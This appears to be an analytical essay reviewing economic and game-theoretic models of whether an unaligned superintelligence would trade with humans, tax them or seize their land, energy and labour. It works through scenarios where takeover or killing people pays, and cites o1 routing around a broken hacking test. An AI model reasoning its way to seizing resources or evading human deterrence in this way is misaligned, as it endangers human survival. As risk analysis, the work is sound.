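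Deterrence also depends heavily on how quickly the AI could rebuild. Suppose the attack on the factories would make it lose three years of output. If its discount factor is 0.95 per year, those years make up about 14% of the value of its whole future. If the factor is 0.999, they make up about 0.3%, and the threat would hardly deter it. A more patient AI therefore has less to fear from damage it can repair, which is awkward for Salib and Goldstein because their case for trade needs a patient AI.

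### How much power is too much

Salib and Goldstein concede that cooperation is impossible with a sufficiently powerful AI, but they think such an AI would have to be extraordinarily strong. It would need cheap weapons that killed people without damaging anything useful, and too quickly for the victims to destroy their own resources out of spite.

This condition is too strict, because an AI can gain by attacking even when its expected losses are well above zero. The deterrence calculation shows this once it includes everything the AI would lose by fighting. Suppose that people hold resources worth 20 to an AI, and that it expects to lose 3 through retaliation, 5 through destruction and 4 through the end of trade. These losses are all substantial, but they total only 12, so the AI gains 8 by attacking. Salib and Goldstein accept the principle behind this calculation, since they write that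 what matters is whether takeover is worth more than continued cooperation.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* sets a much lower threshold for negotiation to fail, since it ties success to a balance of power. In its example, peace between two nuclear-armed countries is stable while each can destroy the other, but not once one finds a way to destroy its rival with high certainty. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, because the bargaining range shows that a side with a 99% chance of winning can still prefer an agreement, especially if its weaker opponent can destroy what the stronger side wants. But the paper's pessimism is justified for agreements that would both leave people with much and last. Without scorched earth, the AI in the example would concede less than 2%, and it would keep even that agreement only while breaking it would leave it worse off.

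The AI could also work to reduce those costs. According to the paper, a self-preserving AI's first step would be to end its dependence on humans. It could run as many copies of itself as its computers allowed and use robots for physical work. Until robots were capable enough, it could pay people or companies to do the rest. Under Salib and Goldstein's scheme, these would be ordinary, enforceable contracts, and people might sell the AI the factories and power stations it needed to become independent of them.

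## Trade models and the value of human labour

Salib and Goldstein's case for contract rights works only if an AI always gains something by trading with people, however capable it becomes. The usual reason for thinking so is *comparative advantage*, which the English economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Someone has a comparative advantage in making a thing if he gives up less to make it than others would, even if they are better at everything.

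### Hamburgers and cat videos

In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a human who spends 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, and an AI that spends 5 joules on a hamburger and 20 on a video. The AI is far more efficient at both, but it gives up four hamburgers for every video it makes, while the human gives up only one. The human therefore has a comparative advantage in videos, and both sides gain if a video trades for between one and four hamburgers.

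Suppose one video trades for two hamburgers. The human gets two hamburgers by spending 10,000 joules on a video, instead of 20,000 making the hamburgers. The AI gets a video by spending 10 joules on two hamburgers, instead of 20 making the video.

The AI would gain far more by taking the human's energy than by trading. A thousand of these trades save the AI 10,000 joules but use 10 million joules of the human's energy. The AI could make 500,000 videos with that much energy, compared with the thousand the human makes.

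Armstrong concludes that the AI would try to seize the human's resources even with a very small chance of success. If the human could make a hundred videos a day and the world lasted only one day, he thinks a one in fifty thousand chance would be enough. He seems to ignore the trade the AI would lose if it failed. A day's trade is worth 1,000 joules to the AI and a day's stolen energy is worth a million, so it should prefer trade unless its chance of success is above one in a thousand. That is still a very low threshold for a superintelligence, although the threat of retaliation would raise it.

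### What the theorem leaves out

Ricardo compared trade with each side working alone. He took it for granted that neither side can seize the other's resources. On that assumption, trade benefits both, because either side can refuse a bad deal. But it does not follow that trade benefits a side more than robbery would. A conqueror could also use comparative advantage, by assigning each captive the work she was relatively best at and keeping everything she produced beyond what she needed to survive.

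Armstrong explains that rich countries do not usually invade their trading partners because much of a country's wealth is in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would need time to win over or rebuild. War is also costly and hard to justify to the public. These reasons would matter less to an AI that only wanted the land and the energy.

The theorem also leaves out *upkeep cost*, the land, energy and materials needed to keep humans alive and working, valued at their best other use. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 10,000 joules would run it for about 100 seconds. Growing the food takes much more energy. Suppose that crops turn 1% of sunlight into food and solar panels turn 20% into electricity. The field that feeds one person could then supply 2,000 watts to computers. If an AI could do that person's work on less than 2,000 watts, it would get more out of the field by replacing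 the crops with panels.

Dealing with people also takes time and energy, because the AI has to explain what it wants, wait for it and check the result. If this took 15 joules per video in Armstrong's example, buying a video would take the AI 25 joules in all, and it would do better to make its own with 20.

### Ants we cannot hire

People who doubt that an AI would trade with us often point out that we do not trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this is because we cannot tell ants what we want or promise to pay them, not because they have nothing to offer. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase pests off crops and look for leaks behind walls. We could not get these services by force, since killing ants and taking their crumbs would not get this work done.

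Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and guesses that $5 a day would tempt them away from foraging. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, such a colony could move about 70 grams a day, probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner in the United States charges around $35 an hour, so the ants would be worth more than their upkeep if we could talk to them.

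An AI *could* talk to us, so Grace argues that we should not expect to become useless to it as soon as it becomes powerful. She is right that being weak is different from being useless. But the ants in her example would be useful because they are tiny and people cannot build cheap machines of that size. A superintelligence could presumably build a machine for any job it wanted done. Grace accepts that people may eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us, and disputes only that this has to happen at the same time as AI becomes very powerful.

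She also mentions a deal that requires no skill. If we could tell ants to leave the house or die, both sides would be better off, since we would save the trouble of killing them. People could similarly offer to get out of an AI's way. But the AI would offer them no more than the resources it would take to remove them, and that amount would fall as its weapons improved.

### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

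Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, disputes some people's view that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. An AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 ten-billionths of its energy by leaving a gap to light the Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77. Arnault can spare $77, but that is no reason to expect him to give it to you.

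You also could not easily get the $77 by selling him a biscuit. Even if he valued it at more than $77, he would not pay that much if he could buy one for less elsewhere. To pay for their sunlight, people would have to use it to make something that the AI could not make more cheaply from the same light.

This is a good answer to the argument from size. It also shows how little an AI would have to care about people to spare them, since even a very weak preference might be worth 4.5 ten-billionths of its income. But the small fraction does not help people who hope to trade, because whether they can pay for the light depends on what they and the AI could each do with it, not on the AI's total wealth.

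Yudkowsky also has to assume that the AI would want all the sunlight it could get. He argues that companies train AIs to be tenacious because tenacious systems solve hard problems. His example is a hacking test given to OpenAI's o1 model. The software o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start, so o1 found another way into the testing system, started the software itself and got the answer. This is evidence of persistence at a task, but a persistent agent can still have limited wants, like a mountaineer who tries very hard to reach a summit and then goes home.

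### What happened to the horses

Yudkowsky adds that comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory when cars arrived. Horses were still relatively better at pulling things than at anything else, but most were no longer worth the cost of their hay. In the United States, the number of horses fell by about three quarters between the 1910s and the 1950s. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) thinks that food, which was getting cheaper, mattered less than city land for stables and the time people spent looking after horses, both of which had become more valuable for other purposes.

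Horses illustrate upkeep cost well, but they are a poor test of Ricardo's theorem because they never traded with anyone. They did not own themselves and could not refuse an offer. Their owners compared what a horse could do with what it cost to keep.

A common reply is that people can learn new jobs and horses could not. This has helped people against earlier machines, which could each do only a few things, but it would not help much against an AI that learned every new job faster than they did. People also own property and vote, which horses do not, but these advantages matter only as long as the AI respects them. Many of today's horses are alive because people are fond of them and enjoy riding them, not because they have any advantage over tractors.

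### When an AI has better things to do

In his essay, Smith mainly argues that people could still have plenty of well-paid work even if AI becomes better than them at everything. Suppose an AI running on a given amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor can produce only $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 in an hour of electrical engineering, using it for medicine would waste $1,000, so it is better for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient.

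Smith says this argument would hold even if computers became cheaper. As a society gets richer, it finds more valuable uses for AI, so the opportunity cost of using AI for an ordinary job (the value of what it could have done instead) keeps rising.

The argument works only if AI is short of something that people do not need. Computing power is a good candidate because human brains do not run on chips, but energy and land are not, since people need them too. Smith stressed this condition when he republished the essay in 2026 and recommended legal limits on the land and energy that data centres can use.

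The condition matters so much because the resources that support the doctor could run AI instead. Suppose that the energy and land that support her for an hour could run a tenth as much computing power as the AI engineer uses. They would then produce $200 worth of engineering, exactly as much as she produces. If they could run any more than that, the AI's owner could outbid her for them. If engineering were worth $20,000 an hour, a hundredth as much computing power would be enough to match her output, unless the price of her services also rose tenfold. The rising value of the AI's time therefore protects the doctor's job but also makes her food more expensive.

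Smith doubts that energy will be the main limit. The cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so something else must be making computing power scarce. A May 2026 Econlib article makes a similar case from the size of transistors. Today's chips have gates about 48 nanometres apart, and a carbon atom is about 0.34 nanometres wide, so density can improve only about 140-fold.

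These are reasonable grounds to expect computing power to stay scarce for some time. But a limit on how much fits on one chip does not limit the number of chips. An AI that could build and run its own factories could keep making chips until it ran short of materials, land and energy, and it would then compete with people for all three.

### What fixes the wage

Economists have recently modelled what people would earn if AI could do all work. The best-known model is in Restrepo (2025), *We Won't be Missed*. Restrepo assumes that AI can do any job if it has enough computing power, and that its supply of computing power keeps growing. He concludes that a worker's wage will depend on how much computing power her work saves.

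Suppose replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes 50 units of computing power, and each unit could produce $1 of value elsewhere. No hospital would pay her more than $50 an hour, because it could replace her for that amount. If AI and people both do this kind of work, competition between employers will bring her wage to exactly $50. If only people do it, her wage must be lower, because otherwise automating the job would be profitable.

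In the simplest version of the model, total output in the long run is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the computing power available, *H* is the computing power that would be needed to replace all human work, and *A* is the output from one unit. Workers receive the fraction *H*/(*Q* + *H*). With a hundred nurses like the one above, *H* is 5,000. If *Q* is also 5,000, the nurses receive half of all income. If *Q* grows to 495,000, they receive 1%, although each still earns $50 an hour.

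Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers perform about 10²¹. By these figures, those computers could replace between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, though doing a job may take much less computing than imitating a whole brain. He also cites a long-run estimate of 10⁵⁴ operations a second for computers, which would make the combined computing power of eight billion brains negligible by comparison.

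Restrepo asks why AI and people do not specialise, as Ricardo's theorem seems to recommend. He separates *bottleneck* work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which it can grow without. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, and live entertainment may be supplementary. If people did half of the bottleneck work and AI did the rest, AI's half would grow with computing power while the human half stayed the same size. Eventually it would be profitable to use AI for the human half too. People might keep some supplementary jobs, but only at wages too low to make automation worthwhile.

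He adds that Ricardo's theorem never required both sides to specialise. When one side is much larger, it makes everything, and its costs set the prices. In Armstrong's example, a very large AI economy would give four hamburgers for a video, because that is what it gives up to make one. The human would gain a lot from this trade, but the AI would gain nothing.

This weakens the hope that trade would make an AI value people. At $50 an hour, the nurse saves her employer exactly what she costs. An AI employer would therefore lose nothing if she died, and it could use the resources that had kept her alive. If it were the only employer, it could pay her less and profit from her work, but the profit could never exceed the value of the computing power she saved.

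Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI, because they could otherwise set up a zone without AI and work as before. He acknowledges that this argument fails if land or energy is also scarce, since the zone would have to compete for it, though he expects AI to help increase the supply. The argument also depends on Ricardo's assumption that each side can be left alone, since an AI that could seize the zone's land would not have to match its wages.

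In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less optimistic about wages. They point out that materials such as rare earth minerals could remain scarce however much computing power there was. They also doubt that workers would gain if today's partly automated economy became fully automated, and they worry that the owners of AI companies could become powerful enough to stop paying workers what their work is worth.

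### When work no longer pays for food

Partial automation often raises wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling share of income going to workers accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They expect further automation to raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. But the economist Anton Korinek, in *The economics of transformative AI*, expects wages to rise only until automation reaches some threshold, and then to collapse. If he is right, good wages during the early stages of automation are weak evidence about what happens at the end.

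*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's assumptions so that physical work takes far more computing power than mental work, and finds that people could then keep doing physical work for a long time. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that income from work need not vanish as the last human tasks disappear, if technology or investment makes the remaining work productive enough. Both results are more reassuring about the coming decades than about a superintelligence that could design good robots.

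Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains how wages could fall too low to live on. He uses a standard formula for output,

*Y* = *T* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ,

where *T* is technology, *L* is labour (human or AI), *K* is capital such as factories, and *W* is land or any other resource that investment cannot increase. The exponents add up to 1. If labour and capital both grow *N*-fold while land and technology stay the same, the formula implies that wages are divided by *N*ᶜ.

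If *c* is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital cuts wages by half. The wage of someone who earns twenty times what she needs to survive would fall to subsistence only after about a ten-trillion-fold increase. If *c* is 0.5, a 400-fold increase is enough. Natural resources earn only a small share of income today, which suggests that *c* is low and that wages could take a very long time to fall this way. But the formula assumes that this share stays fixed, and the share could rise a good deal if AIs needed land and energy and had no substitute for them.

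Better technology would push wages up in the meantime. Barnett thinks it could do so for many years, but doubts it could do so forever. Productivity that grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and the survivors could then earn more. AI removes this floor, because if AIs can do all the work, wages can fall to what it costs to run an AI, even if a human could not live on that. Comparative advantage does not prevent this, since it implies only that people could find work, not that the work would pay enough to buy sufficient food. Barnett guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100.

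### Living on property

People whose work is worth nothing could still live well if they owned assets. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that full automation will make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because they will have income from investments. Their company sells automation, so they have a stake in this prediction, but the economics is sound as long as people keep what they own. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), owners of scarce resources such as land gain when those resources become more expensive. A family that nobody would hire could therefore live comfortably by renting out its land for a data centre.

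Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider what happens if AIs own property too. If the AIs respect human property, people and AIs can each accumulate capital, and the human share of the economy shrinks towards zero. This might be tolerable, since a tiny share of an enormous economy can still be a good income. But the AIs may come into conflict with people over land, energy or minerals. Growiec and his colleagues accept that a sufficiently capable AI could then take all the capital and set human incomes at any level, possibly zero. They recommend taxes and basic incomes on the assumption that this does not happen.

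Hobbes thought that there is no property where no common power can enforce it. If he was right, owning a field would not protect a family from an AI that no court could control. Owning it might even make things worse, because if the rent others would pay for the field rose from 5 to 500, an AI would gain a hundred times as much by taking it, and the family would be no better able to fight back. A family that could physically shut down a power station would have more leverage, but that leverage would come from the threat of sabotage and would not depend on legal ownership.

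### Things that only humans can supply

An AI might still want something from people that it could not make for itself, such as human service. Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human therapist if a superhuman one were always available and never tired. He treats the "human touch" as something AI can make up for with more computing power. Thompson and colleagues disagree in the case of sport, where a faster robot would not replace a human runner because spectators care that the athletes are human and have to struggle.

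They are right about human spectators, but an AI indifferent to humans would not pay to watch them. People could go on paying one another to sing, play football and wait at tables, as long as they had enough to live on, but this would give the AI no reason to supply them with food or land. It might hire human waiters to please human customers who owned something it wanted, but it would no longer need the waiters if it could seize what the customers owned.

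People also have information to trade. A fisherman who knows where the rocks are is valuable to a ship's captain until the captain has a chart. An AI might want to learn what people know about their work, their languages or their own minds, but once it had recorded this it would have no reason to keep trading for it. It might have a more lasting interest in studying how people behave, perhaps to predict what intelligent aliens would do. That could be a reason to keep some people alive, but not necessarily to keep all eight billion alive or to leave them free.

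Workers' goodwill also has value, because willing workers are less likely to break the machines. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that an AI would hesitate to rob people who could respond by producing less, but makes an exception for an AI that does not rely on what they produce. Their goodwill would then matter only to the extent that they could still cause trouble.

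Some AIs might want things because humans made them. An AI that collected handmade pots and rejected even perfect copies would have to keep some potters alive. It would not need to care about the potters, and a few thousand might be enough.

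## Models of a ruling AI and of rival AIs

Trade gives an AI little reason to spare people if it can take what they make. The economist Henry Thompson argues in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* that taking everything people make would often be a mistake, even for an AI that nobody could punish. Another economist, Tyler Cowen, had complained that people who expect disaster from AI do not offer serious models of it, and he welcomed Thompson's model on Marginal Revolution in *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025).

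Thompson's imaginary AI gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and for that it needs zinc, which humans own. He puts it in four situations, each worse for humans than the last.

### Punishment and escape

In the first situation, a government can still punish the AI by fining it, limiting its electricity or cutting it off from the internet. The AI decides whether to buy or steal the zinc, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. They will punish it only if they would lose less by doing so than by tolerating it. If they would lose 5 by tolerating a theft and 8 by punishing it, they will let it pass, and an AI that can work this out will steal.

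Thompson compares this to the way societies tolerate some crime. But an AI could commit a thousand such thefts, and people who expected that would do better to punish the first one, even at a loss. The model leaves out this possibility because it ends after one theft.

In the second situation, the AI is too strong for any government, but equally strong AIs rule the neighbouring territories. Each can rob only the people in its own territory. If the local AI steals everything, people move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory and never bring it back. The AI therefore has a reason to *skim*, taking little enough that people keep their production where it is. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

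Such a market would protect people whose work was valuable and who could do it elsewhere. But they could not take their land with them, and an AI that wanted their valley for solar panels would prefer that they leave. The rival AI would also need a reason to let them in and to rob them less than the first AI did. Thompson suggests that the rival might have less demand for zinc, but in that case it would also have less use for the refugees.

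### The stationary bandit

In the third situation people have nowhere to go, because one AI rules everyone or several AIs have agreed not to compete. Thompson relies here on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of dictatorship. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) contrasts "roving bandits" with a "stationary bandit". Roving bandits take whatever they find, because the next gang would take anything they left. As a result, people soon stop producing much worth stealing. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out does better by taking a regular share, which amounts to a tax.

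Olson held that such a ruler has an *encompassing interest* in his territory, because he gains whenever it becomes more productive. Suppose he takes half of all output. If a bridge costs him 4 and raises output by 10, his share of the increase is 5, so he will build it even if he doesn't care about the people who use it.

Let *S* be what the AI gets by seizing everything now, *T* what it gets each year by taxing, and *s* what it gets in each later year if it has already seized everything. Let *δ* be its discount factor from one year to the next. Taxing forever is worth

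*T* + *δT* + *δ*²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − *δ*),

and seizing is worth *S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*). So taxing is at least as good when

*T* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives Thompson's condition:

*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*).

The same condition covers skimming in the second situation, where *s* is what the AI can still take after people have moved.

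If *S* is 100, *T* is 20 and *s* is 5, the AI will tax when its discount factor is at least 80/95, or about 0.84. With a factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 200 and seizing 145, but with a factor of 0.8, taxing is worth 100 and seizing 120.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to tax people rather than rob them, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against a proposal to make AIs safer by giving them only short-term goals. If the AI were still strong enough to rob everyone, such goals would make it more likely to take everything at once.

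But an AI that could live forever may still expect to lose power. Olson pointed out that an autocrat who expects a short reign gains by confiscating any asset whose tax yield over that reign is less than its value. If an AI thinks it has a one-in-five chance each year of losing power to a rival or a newer version, next year's taxes are worth at most 0.8 of this year's to it. That is below the 0.84 threshold, so it will seize everything however patient it is. Rival AIs could therefore help people by competing for them, or harm them by making each ruler less sure of keeping power.

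Thompson adds that the AI might limit its own power, for example by promising a fixed tax rate, so that people would invest more. Their investments would raise *T*, but also *S*, since there would be more to seize. Nobody could enforce the promise, so the AI would keep it only while it gained more by taxing than by seizing.

In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), Cowen doubted Olson's theory because real dictators such as Stalin and Mao did not behave like profit-maximising businessmen. This objection is weaker against Thompson, since an AI that wanted only paperclips might be more single-minded than any dictator. But even a perfectly rational ruler may care more about its safety than its revenue. In the example with a factor of 0.9, taxing yields 55 more than seizing. If the AI expected to lose more than 55 to rebellion by leaving people with their wealth, it would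 do better to ruin them.

### When the AI can use the land itself

The result depends most on the assumption that *s* is small. Thompson argues that it is small because people who have lost everything have little incentive to produce more, and because the seizure may destroy skills and equipment. He also appeals to comparative advantage to explain why the AI would leave zinc production to humans. These arguments all depend on the assumption that the mines and fields would produce much less if people stopped working them.

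Suppose instead that the AI could work them with its own machines and get 30 a year. The condition would then require a discount factor of at least 80/70, which is impossible because no discount factor can exceed 1.

| Discount factor | Taxing people | Seizing, if the land then yields 5 | Seizing, if the AI gets 30 from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 120 | 220 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 145 | 370 |
| 0.99 | 2,000 | 595 | 3,070 |

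The AI's patience protects people if only they can work the land. But if the AI can work it better, patience makes things worse for them, because a patient AI gives more weight to all the years in which it would get 30 instead of 20.

If the machines cost 500 to build, the AI would lose 400 in the first year, after counting the 100 it seized, and gain 30 in every later year. It would then replace people only if its discount factor were above about 0.977. An AI with a factor of 0.95 would keep taxing people, while one with a factor of 0.99 would replace them. Thompson warns about short-term goals, but here the far-sighted AI is the dangerous one.

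Thompson concludes that full confiscation happens only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot escape it, and it is impatient. This is right only if people pay more in tax than the AI could earn by using the same resources itself. Otherwise, the first two conditions are enough.

### Payment in advance

In the fourth situation, the AI has only one chance to rob people, perhaps because there are many AIs and none expects to control the same people for long. Thompson adapts a model that the economist Peter Leeson built to explain trade with bandits in Africa. In this model, people produce only what they need to live, so there is almost nothing to steal. The AI can rob them, ignore them, or pay them for zinc they have not yet produced.

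Let *E* be the value of that zinc to the AI once it arrives, *I* the value of ignoring people and looking elsewhere, and *β* the discount factor for the time it has to wait. The AI will pay in advance if *βE* ≥ *I*, which means *β* ≥ *I*/*E*. If *E* is 50 and *I* is 30, *β* must be at least 0.6. A less patient AI would ignore people, and they would stay poor.

People can exercise this form of sabotage power without organising, because a farmer who expects thieves to take any surplus has a reason not to grow one, whatever his neighbours do. Thompson thinks that if cooperation is possible even in this case, it should be possible in many other desperate situations.

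But an AI strong enough to steal the zinc could also take its payment back. Thompson's game ends when people deliver, so the AI never gets the chance. The arrangement would be safer if people received something they could use up before delivering the zinc, such as food or medical treatment. The model also assumes that an AI with no interest in their zinc would leave them and their land alone. And it gives the AI no way to force them to work.

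### Slaves and bystanders

Thompson sees an AI that enslaved people as another stationary ruler with a stake in their output. It would give them food, health care and education if these increased what it could take from them in the long run, and would not torture them if that made them produce less. He concludes that its self-interest would protect them from "gratuitous cruelty".

Thompson's argument rules out only gratuitous cruelty, not cruelty that profits the owner. Slaves gain little by working hard, so their owners have often used pain to make them do it. The argument also doesn't protect anyone who costs more to keep than he produces. Suppose a worker costs 5 a year to keep and produces 8. The owner has a reason to feed him, but not to spend 3 a year on schooling that would raise his output by 2. If the worker grows old and produces only 4, the owner no longer has a reason to feed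 him. An AI could follow this policy perfectly and keep only a few million people alive.

Thompson also considers an AI that is self-sufficient and wants nothing that humans own. It would have little reason to rob them, but might still poison their air or water as a side effect of its work. He suggests people could bribe it to stop, an idea that goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. The worse the damage, the more reason they would have to find a way to pay.

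This confuses wanting to bribe an AI with being able to. If the AI wants nothing that people have, they cannot bribe it, however desperate they are. If it does want something, it could take the bribe and go on polluting, unless someone could enforce the bargain.

### Other AIs as allies

Thompson mostly treats rival AIs as competing rulers, but they might also be allies of humans. Hobbes's argument from confederacy would then apply again, since people too weak to threaten an AI on their own could still help another AI threaten it.

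Jordan's *Pillage and property* models anarchy as a game in which any group can rob a less powerful one at no cost or risk. In the version described in Jung's *Spatial Pillage Game* (2008), a group's power is its total wealth. Suppose one party owns half of everything and two others own a quarter each. The richest could rob one of the others, which would give it three quarters of the wealth and let it rob the last one too. The two poorer parties therefore have a reason to defend each other, and together they are just strong enough to do it.

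Now suppose two AIs own 50% and 49%, and humans own 1%. The second AI can take the humans' 1%. The two AIs then own half each, and neither can rob the other. The first AI has lost nothing, so it had no reason to defend the humans.

Jordan proved that the only stable distributions are those in which each party owns nothing, everything, or a share of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. So if humans were the poorest party with any property, some other party would have to be exactly as poor. These fractions would not hold if robbery were risky, but the reasoning behind them applies more widely. Nobody in the model respects property, so a party keeps what it has only if others need its strength to protect themselves.

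Humans' natural allies might therefore be the weaker AIs. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models an economy with several AIs, in which the most powerful ones bring no economic benefit to humans or to less capable AIs in any equilibrium. But even together, humans and the weaker AIs might be too weak. In *Pillage games with multiple stable sets*, MacKenzie, Kerber and Rowat (2015) constructed games in which some agents are inherently more powerful than others, and the powerful could overcome everyone else under almost every distribution of wealth.

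Humans would be better placed if their support could decide contests between strong AIs. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) analysed ruling coalitions whose members cannot make binding political promises. Such a coalition lasts only if it can beat any challenger and no part of it can break away to form a new ruling coalition that would itself last.

Suppose that one AI has 100 units of power, a second has 90, and humans have 15. The two AIs could easily throw the humans out, but the first AI could then throw out the second, which is weaker. The second AI therefore has a selfish reason to keep the humans in, which makes them safe with only 7% of the power.

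But the humans' position is precarious. If they had only 5 units, the first AI could beat everyone else together and would rule alone. If both AIs had exactly 100, they could throw the humans out and neither would have to fear the other. Trade could also upset the balance. In *Power and efficiency in production pillage games*, Jordan considers owners whose land would produce more under other owners. They would refuse to give it up, because they might then lose the power to make anyone compensate them. Humans might likewise have to turn down profitable offers for their land and power stations.

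In this example, the second AI needs the humans only because it cannot rely on the first AI's promises. That raises the question of whether AIs could make promises to one another that they would keep.

### Law among AIs

Robin Hanson, another economist, thinks the law that AIs need among themselves could also protect people. In *Prefer Law to Values*, on Overcoming Bias, he compares humans in a world of vastly more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees would mainly want the locals to respect property, and would not need them to share their values or want their skills. If robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they used with humans, people could live comfortably on what Hanson calls their "retirement income".

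He repeated the advice in Overcoming Bias' *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, and added that people should make the line between humans and robots less conspicuous than other divisions. This fits his argument, because a Hobbesian AI would respect human property only if robbing humans might endanger its own. If its fellow AIs robbed all the humans today, it might worry that they would rob the older AIs next. That worry becomes more reasonable as the line between humans and AIs gets harder to draw.

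*Might law save us from uncaring AI* replies that such a law would protect humans only while most of those enforcing it, weighted by power, remained committed to it. A majority could rob a minority today, but this does not happen much. The reasons for this will probably apply to AIs too if they apply to any agents who live under laws, but may not if they depend on empathy or on a human liking for conformity.

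If Anyone Builds It argues that AIs could agree on rules that leave humans out. A man who takes eggs from his hen does not get a reputation as a thief, and his neighbours go on trading with him. Similarly, an AI could take human property without making other AIs doubt that it would respect theirs.

AIs might also have ways of trusting one another that people lack. They could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could see they were honest, or build a third AI that both sides trusted to represent them. Humans could not safely rely on these methods, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. If the AIs with 100 and 90 units of power could do this, the weaker one would no longer need humans to protect it from the stronger.

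The hen is an imperfect comparison, because no farmer's wealth depends on respecting hens' property. AIs might start out owning shares in human companies, lending money to people and renting their land. Cancelling every human claim would then cause losses for many AIs and disputes about who should bear them. These losses would be temporary, though. Suppose that taking human property would add 1% to the AIs' income every year, and that sorting out the claims would cost them 5% of one year's income. They would recover the cost in five years, which patient AIs would think worthwhile unless they could not agree on how to share the gains.

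Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for a period when many AIs exist, cannot read one another's minds, and own property that is thoroughly mixed with people's. It gives no reason to expect people to be safe from a single dominant AI, which *If Anyone Builds It* treats as at least as plausible as a society of AIs.

### The fear of someone stronger

Even a single dominant AI might worry that something stronger existed somewhere else. In *The Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge recalled a rule he attributed to the mathematician I. J. Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge liked the idea but admitted it was hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

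Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, supposes that in some worlds humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and spreads through the universe. Humanity could then run many simulations of worlds like ours in which an unfriendly AI takes over. If the simulated AI leaves people alone and rewrites its own code so that it can never harm them, humanity rewards it with ten real planets. If it harms them, the best it can expect is a computer to run on. An AI that had just taken over the real world would not know whether it was in one of these simulations.

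Let *p* be the probability that the AI is being tested. Sparing people gains it ten planets if it is being tested and loses it one planet, Earth, if it is not. It should spare them if 10*p* > 1 − *p*, so *p* must be above 1/11, or about 9%. But if leaving people alone would delay its expansion and lose it a hundred planets, *p* would have to be above about 91%.

Matolcsi would also reward an AI with two planets if it killed everyone but kept running digital copies of their minds. If running the copies took almost no resources, an AI would prefer this option whenever *p* was below 1/9, or about 11%. So an AI that only weakly suspected it was being tested might copy people and then kill them.

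Nate Soares objects that humans may succeed too rarely for an AI to take their rewards seriously. If success depended on 75 coin tosses all landing heads, it would happen in about one world in 4 × 10²². Matolcsi replies that humanity's chances may have been much better 200 years ago, and that worlds that branched off then would count too. Soares also doubts that successful humans would want to use their planets this way. Matolcsi answers that some would, and has promised to do it himself if he gets the chance.

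An exchange in *Alignment by default* raises a different problem, which is that if the AI gives only a tiny probability to being tested, other tiny probabilities could outweigh it, such as the chance that surviving humans would build a rival AI. An AI that could quickly take complete control would have less to fear from survivors, so it might be more willing to spare them. This reverses Hobbes's argument, since people would be safer the less they could threaten the AI.

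It is also hard to know what a stronger agent would want. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that much more powerful beings probably exist, because we may be living in a simulation or the universe may be large enough to contain many advanced civilisations. He thinks a superintelligence could have selfish reasons to respect any norms these beings shared. But he allows that those norms might give more powerful civilisations more votes, and so might not favour the weak. *What can we say about the cosmic host* adds that these civilisations could have very different preferences. If some rewarded an AI for sparing people and others for using Earth efficiently, the incentives might cancel out.

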